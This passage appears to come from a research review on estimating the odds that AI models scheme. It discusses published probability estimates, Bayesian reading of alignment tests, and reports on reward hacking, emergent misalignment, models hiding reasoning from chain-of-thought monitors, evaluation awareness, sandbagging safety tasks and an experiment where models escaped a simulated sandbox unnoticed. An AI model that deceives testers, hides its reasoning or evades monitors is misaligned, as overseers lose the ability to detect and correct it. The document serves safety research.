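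It is also unclear whether real models behave like this when rewards are equal. The effect comes from giving each strategy its own score. In a simple model of natural selection, where growth depends only on fitness, two equally fit types would keep the same ratio apart from chance fluctuations. Strategies in a real network share most of their weights, so practising one may strengthen the other. Geodesic presents its model as an aid to intuition, and its open problems include finding other ways to represent the strategies. It cites one experiment, by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which purpose-built language models showed similar learning.

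### Traits that nobody rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, avoid assumptions about separate scores by keeping account of the answers themselves. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

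ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A training step changes the share of answers that have a trait by the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability. This is the selection part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and a training step makes each of these 1.5 times as likely, flattering answers then make up 30%, and the covariance is 0.1. The step might have had this effect because flattery happened to accompany correct answers, even if the reward depended only on correctness.

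To test this, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and put another person's suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied across runs from 10% to 90%. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. This happened with all three seeds, so the recipe reliably produced a trait that nobody had asked for. The equation also closely tracked the change.

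The equation uses the probabilities after the training step, so the developer can use it to account for a change but not to forecast one. It also requires a way to score the trait, and nobody has one for scheming.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

A model can reason about how to please its grader on many tasks, but a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with those puzzles. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, builds a simplified version of this in which the model approaches each task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a skill specific to that kind of task. The model gets better at whichever approach it uses, and some of what it learns carries over to similar tasks.

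A single task can favour either reward-seeking or local skills. But if reasoning about the reward gives better results at the start, on average, and carries over to other tasks at least as well as local skills do, adding more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely to win, even if it was very rare before training. The number of tasks required, plotted against the initial probability on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line. For example, if a hundredfold smaller initial probability required ten times as many tasks, a ten-thousandfold smaller one would require a hundred times as many.

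The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that practising a local skill doesn't help the reward-seeking approach at all. A commenter adds that the model leaves out the computation needed to think about the reward. If that thinking is only added on top of local skills, training might not preserve it.

With a fixed amount of compute, the effect might be even stronger, because each new kind of task leaves less training for tricks that work on only one kind, while a general strategy is trained on all of them. Variety could therefore push the θ for reward-seeking towards 1, whereas in Geodesic's model the result depends on the starting point and luck. The two results don't conflict, because Geodesic's effect selects among equally rewarded strategies, while here the general strategy has an advantage. A model that seeks reward for its own sake also isn't scheming.

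Unlike scheming, reward-seeking has a partial test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) teach a model that its grader prefers one thing and the people it serves another, then see which way its behaviour shifts. Apollo Research, which worked on the study with OpenAI, reports an average shift in the grader's favour of 33% for an ordinary open model and 86% for a version trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The results also indicate that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training proceeds. With enough runs, researchers could use this test to estimate a θ and check the toy models' predictions.

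### From small runs to a large one

Developers can predict the final loss of a large run surprisingly well from small ones, using a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the final loss and C the amount of computing. E is the loss that would remain however large the run became, and a and b are constants. The developer trains several small models with next week's recipe, adjusts E, a and b until the curve fits their losses, and reads off the value for the full run.

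In an invented example, three runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing and end with losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. A curve that continues this halving levels off at a loss of E = 1.7. On that curve, a third hundredfold increase would lower the loss by 0.25, so a run with a million units should end at 1.95. In practice a forecaster would use more than three runs. A curve with three adjustable constants can always be fitted to three points, so with only three runs a forecaster couldn't check whether the curve has the right shape.

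This works because loss measures the same thing at every model size and training directly minimizes it. Loss is also averaged over so many tokens that most differences between seeds cancel out. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy and other measures also improved with size in much the same way across seeds.

Estimating the odds of her benchmark bet from the loss is harder, because a skill may appear in some small runs and not in others. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting the share of runs that acquire the skill separately from the score of those that do. In their addition experiments, both changed gradually with size, even where a single series of runs showed a sudden jump. But this method requires many seeds at each small size, and they used 200.

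Extrapolating a motive from small models to larger ones would require a way to measure it, and the small models would need to have it to some degree. A model too simple to know that it is in training can't scheme, so a curve fitted to such models would predict zero scheming at every size.

Emergent misalignment shows that this worry is realistic even for behaviour researchers can measure. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. The table gives the extra misalignment, in points on a ten-point scale, for the five models with at least one statistically significant result (marked with an asterisk).

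| Model | Weights | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |

Only two models were significantly misaligned with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Someone who tested only small models could easily have concluded that misalignment doesn't occur. Judging by the asterisks alone exaggerates the effect of the seed, because Llama's 0.99 was not significant and Qwen's 1.02 was, which reflects differences in noise more than in misalignment. The models also come from four families with different training histories, so size may not fully explain the results.

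### From one model to the next

An earlier model from the same company may be similar in size, but the company trained it differently, which can matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same number of weights as its base version, but DeepSeek trained it further as an assistant. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, training on insecure code added about twice as much misalignment to the assistant as to the base version.

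One earlier model doesn't justify much confidence about the next. Suppose that a developer's last model did coding tasks equally well whether or not they were part of safety research, while her new one does worse on the safety tasks and doesn't say so. A forecaster who used the last model as the reference class and expected no gap would have been wrong. A forecaster who started with a flat prior and treated successive models as exchangeable would have given the new model a 1/3 chance of showing a gap. She might reasonably have gone higher or lower if she knew that the training recipe had changed.

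The developer also couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the recipe. If every seed of the new recipe would have produced it, then θ is close to 1 and the next model with a similar recipe will probably have it too. If the habit came from a few early samples, as in Geodesic's simulations, repeating the recipe might not reproduce it. Comparing two finished models can't separate these explanations, but several smaller runs of the new recipe with different seeds could, provided that the difference appears at a size she can afford to train repeatedly.

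## What numbers have people given, and what evidence could move them?

Every published probability of scheming is a personal judgement. The figures range from 0.1% or less, in Belrose and Pope's essay, to about 25%, partly because people are answering different questions.

### Who gave which number

Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming estimates a probability of about 25% that scheming is a substantial part of why a certain kind of model performs well. The model pursues goals coherently, knows that it is a model in training and is somewhat better than a human. Its developers pretrained it in the usual way and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith calls the figure subjective and rough. He reached it by weighing the counting argument against reasons to think scheming is less likely, such as that playing along might not protect a model's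 goals from further training, and that a schemer has to spend effort on plotting that an honest model can spend on the task.

Applying his figure to a particular run also requires an estimate of whether its conditions will hold. If the developer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that her model will be coherent and aware enough, and that it can't scheme otherwise, her probability that it will scheme is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

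In an entry for a 2023 essay contest, David Wheaton estimated a probability below 1% that "deceptive alignment", roughly the same thing as scheming, would arise by default in AI powerful enough to transform the economy. He argues that pretraining on human text teaches a model what people mean by following directions and behaving ethically, well before anything gives it long-term goals. When later training starts to give the model goals, it therefore already understands the aim its developers want, and gradient descent can simply make that aim its goal. For scheming to arise, long-term goals would have to come before this understanding or at about the same time. Wheaton finds that hard to imagine, because each training step improves performance only on the current batch.

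The order of events is worth asking about, but a probability of scheming below 1% requires great confidence in the answer. If the argument has a 90% chance of being right, and the probability of scheming is Carlsmith's 25% if it is wrong, the total probability is at least 2.5%. Getting down to 1% would require being at least 96% sure of the argument.

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the probability at roughly 25% for the first AIs able to replace top human experts. His agreement with Carlsmith adds less support than a second measurement would, because people who have read the same arguments can reach the same number without new evidence.

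One later estimate is lower. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 post, puts the probability of scheming at about 15%, down from the 25% or so its writer might have given in 2022. The estimate is for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, and it allows for whatever countermeasures developers use. The odds fall from 1 to 3 to about 1 to 5.7, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over one half for the intervening evidence.

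Much of that evidence came from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has extensive knowledge of AI training, can reason for many steps and sometimes exploits flaws in its rewards. Yet its written reasoning in ordinary training contained no traces of scheming, even in a version whose developers had put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. The post's explanation is that reinforcement learning adds relatively little to such a model. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn the pretrained model into one that reasons, so most of its reasoning patterns still come from human text, in which people working hard on a maths problem are rarely scheming.

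A commenter objected that one of OpenAI's experimental models had speculated at length about what its reward might be. The author replied that those examples came from tests whose prompts pointed towards such behaviour. The post also gives probabilities for six predictions that experiments could check, such as a 75% chance that training like R1's would fail to remove scheming from a model that already schemed. Readers can use these predictions to score some of the reasoning behind the 15% estimate, but they can't score the estimate itself.

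Higher figures in the news are usually for outcomes other than scheming. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The probability of scheming could be higher or lower than his number, because a takeover might come from models that pursue only high scores, and a schemer might never get a chance to attempt one.

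### Expecting to change your mind

All these people expect to learn more, and Carlsmith points out in an essay on AI risk that this limits what they can coherently believe now. A person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the developer were sure that next year's models would raise her credence from 10% to 40%, it should already be 40%.

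The rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. Someone at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If she gave a 60% chance to reaching 2%, the average would be 1.2% even if her credence fell to zero in every other case, and that is more than her current 1%. By the same reasoning, somebody who agrees with Wheaton and gives 1% must give at most a 4% chance to ever reaching 25%.

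The rule applies only to the average change, so people can sometimes predict the direction in which their credence will move, though the rule is often taken to forbid this. Carlsmith describes a case in which growing worry is predictable and reasonable. Suppose the developer gives an 80% chance that her model will be capable enough to scheme, and a 5% chance that it will scheme if it is. Her credence that it will scheme is then 4%. She will probably learn that the model is capable enough, which will raise her credence to 5%. Otherwise it will drop to zero. The likely rise is only one percentage point, and the average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 4%.

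He wrote the essay after noticing that many people, himself included, became more worried each time they tried a new model, even though they had expected models to improve. He thinks a person who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should just say "oops" rather than defend the old number.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the developer starts with a 25% probability that the model is a schemer and has a test that 98% of non-schemers and 90% of schemers pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. A pass lowers her odds from 1/3 to about 0.31, a probability of about 23%.

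| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| One pass | 0.92 | 23% |
| Ten independent passes | 0.43 | 12% |
| Ten passes on near-copies of one test | about 0.92 | about 23% |
| One failure | 5 | 63% |

Before the test, she expects a pass with probability 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.96. So she will very probably become slightly less worried, but there is a 4% chance that she will become much more worried. Her two possible estimates after the test, weighted by their probabilities, average 25%.

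The third row requires the tests to be independent for each kind of model, so that a scheming model that has passed nine of them is no more likely than before to pass the tenth. This is hard to believe, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others written in the same style. If it passes all ten tests for the same reason, the developer learns little more from them than from the first alone.

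Passing every test can count slightly against the model. Suppose an honest model fails each of ten tests at random with probability 0.02, while a schemer sees through all ten with probability 0.90 and otherwise fails them all. The honest model would pass all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so a perfect record would raise the developer's probability that the model is a schemer from 25% to 27%. Before she runs any test, she should write down how she thinks each kind of model would do on the whole set, much as rivals can agree on precursors in advance.

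### Evidence that is harder to fake

To get from 25% to 1%, the developer needs to divide her odds by 33, which would take about 41 independent passes on the test above. A single test would be enough if 99% of honest models passed it and only 3% of schemers did. A test of behaviour is unlikely to be that good, because a schemer chooses its behaviour. It has less control over what happens inside the network, so researchers hope to find signs of deception there.

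The 3% is hard to justify because the method would have to be tested on schemers, and nobody has any that arose naturally. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and check whether colleagues find it, but a model that learned deception from a few deliberate examples may store it differently from one that developed it without them. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether staged cases of misalignment are meaningful evidence.

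Staged cases can at least show that a test is weak. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. But it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests only when it was told in a prompt that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Although Hacker Opus pursues good grades and isn't a schemer, its results give anyone who had assumed that ordinary alignment tests would expose such distorted training an empirical reason to move the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

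Comparing snapshots from different points in a run might provide stronger evidence. An early snapshot can't hide its aims if it doesn't yet know that it is in training. Suppose testers find a bad habit in the early snapshots that disappears just when the model becomes able to recognise tests. Training may have removed the habit, or the model may have learned when to suppress it. If the developer thinks this coincidence has a probability of 0.4 for a schemer and 0.1 for an honest model, seeing it would raise her probability that the model is a schemer from 25% to 57%. Testers could also use snapshots to check Wheaton's argument, by seeing whether the model first develops an understanding of what the developers want or goals that reach beyond the current task. Both comparisons depend on early snapshots being unable to deceive, which is less safe to assume when the pretraining data contains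 a lot of text about AI training.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The revision to 15% relied on a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which is useful evidence as long as a schemer would have to write down its plans. Suppose a schemer that had to do so would have a 0.1 probability of leaving no trace in the testers' sample, while an honest model never leaves any. A clean sample would then lower the developer's probability of scheming from 25% to about 3%. If the schemer can plan without writing, or leave out the incriminating parts, its probability of leaving no trace might rise to 0.8, and the same clean sample would lower the developer's estimate only to 21%.

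This source of evidence is weakening. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are eroding. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are eroding faster than they had anticipated.

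凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers measured the difficulty of the maths problems a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested models only with explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often they do this unprompted. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the 13 models in that study altered their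 reasoning as instructed in between 0.1% and about 15.4% of cases.

In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

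Models also notice tests. In one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. An honest model might well notice a test too, so noticing is only weak evidence of scheming. It mainly makes a pass weaker evidence of honesty, because a schemer that recognizes tests can behave well only during them.

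OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. The British institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

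### How developers state the odds

Developers tend to state their conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026 Anthropic gave almost the same verdict on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

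Terms like "low" and "very low" are easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when a later section described it as "very low". If "low" means 1% and "very low" means 0.1%, the difference is tenfold, and someone who read only the summary could not have noticed it.

These ratings are about harm, so they can be low even if the probability of scheming isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, a 20% chance of being able to do serious damage secretly if it is one, and a 30% chance of getting past the company's defences if it tries. The probability of damage is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, which the company could call low despite the 10% chance of scheming.

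Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February has a section headed "Prior expectations", which covers experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. Evidence from tests comes after it, much as in Bayes' theorem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August grades each line of evidence separately. Its claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, which would seem to cover a successful schemer, has four supports:

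- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- It is unlikely given the tests of the models' alignment.

How strongly these four pieces of evidence support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each grade is the probability that someone starting at even odds would reach from that piece of evidence alone. Together, the four would lower the probability to about 0.2% if they are independent, but to no less than 10% if they overlap completely. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if testers would have noticed a schemer among them, and if a schemer can fool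 current tests, an earlier one might have fooled earlier tests.

Outside reviewers can check some of this reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and didn't redact anything. For its own Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which again summarises the finding in words rather than as a number, AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small operation without humans knowing.

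### A cautious prior for one-off software

Engineers face a similar problem with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It may be the only program of its kind, and they have to decide whether to trust it before it has handled a real emergency. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and other researchers at City University London developed conservative Bayesian inference for such cases. An engineer states only the part of her prior that she can defend. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with what she stated. This is like using a set of priors and always acting on the most pessimistic one.

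Let q be the probability that the program fails when the reactor needs it. Suppose the engineer can defend only a confidence of 1 − x that q is no higher than y. The worst prior that fits puts probability 1 − x on q = y and the remaining x on q = 1, a program that always fails. Hence

P(failure) ≤ x + (1 − x)y

If she is 99% confident that the program fails at most once in a thousand emergencies, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1 in 91, and nearly all of it comes from her 1% doubt.

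Testing helps, because a program that always fails would fail its first test. Suppose she can defend a probability p that the program has no faults at all, perhaps because she has a mathematical proof and mostly trusts its assumptions. The program then passes n tests chosen at random from the situations it will face in use. If a faulty program would fail with probability q each time, Bayes' theorem gives

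P(next use fails) = (1 − p) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ]

She can't defend any particular q, so she uses the one that makes this as large as possible. A large q would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and a tiny q hardly matters, so the worst value is in between, close to 1/n. With p = 0.9 and 1,000 passed tests, the bound is about 1 in 25,000, compared with 1 in 1,002 from a flat prior over q. The claim she can defend improves the result a great deal, without her having to invent the rest of the prior.

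The method could suit some questions about a trained model, such as how often it will give ordinary customers dangerous answers, if testers sample their prompts from real use. But the developer would struggle to defend a value for p. Nobody can prove that billions of weights, which no person wrote, meet a specification, as engineers sometimes can for a short program. If p is zero, the formula reduces to q, and the worst case is arbitrarily close to certain failure, however many tests the model has passed. The developer would need another starting claim, such as a defensible limit on q based on earlier models.

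Scheming also violates the assumption that the model fails as often in tests as in use. In the worst case consistent with the developer's 25%, a scheming model passes every test and acts at its first real opportunity, so even after a thousand passes, her upper bound on the probability of such a betrayal is still 25%.

She can lower the 25% bound only by defending a claim about how well the tests distinguish schemers from honest models. If she can show that any schemer has at least an even chance of failing a certain test, and that honest models always pass it, then one pass lowers the bound to 14%. The British institute's results make such a claim harder to defend with each new model if the test depends on reading the model's reasoning.
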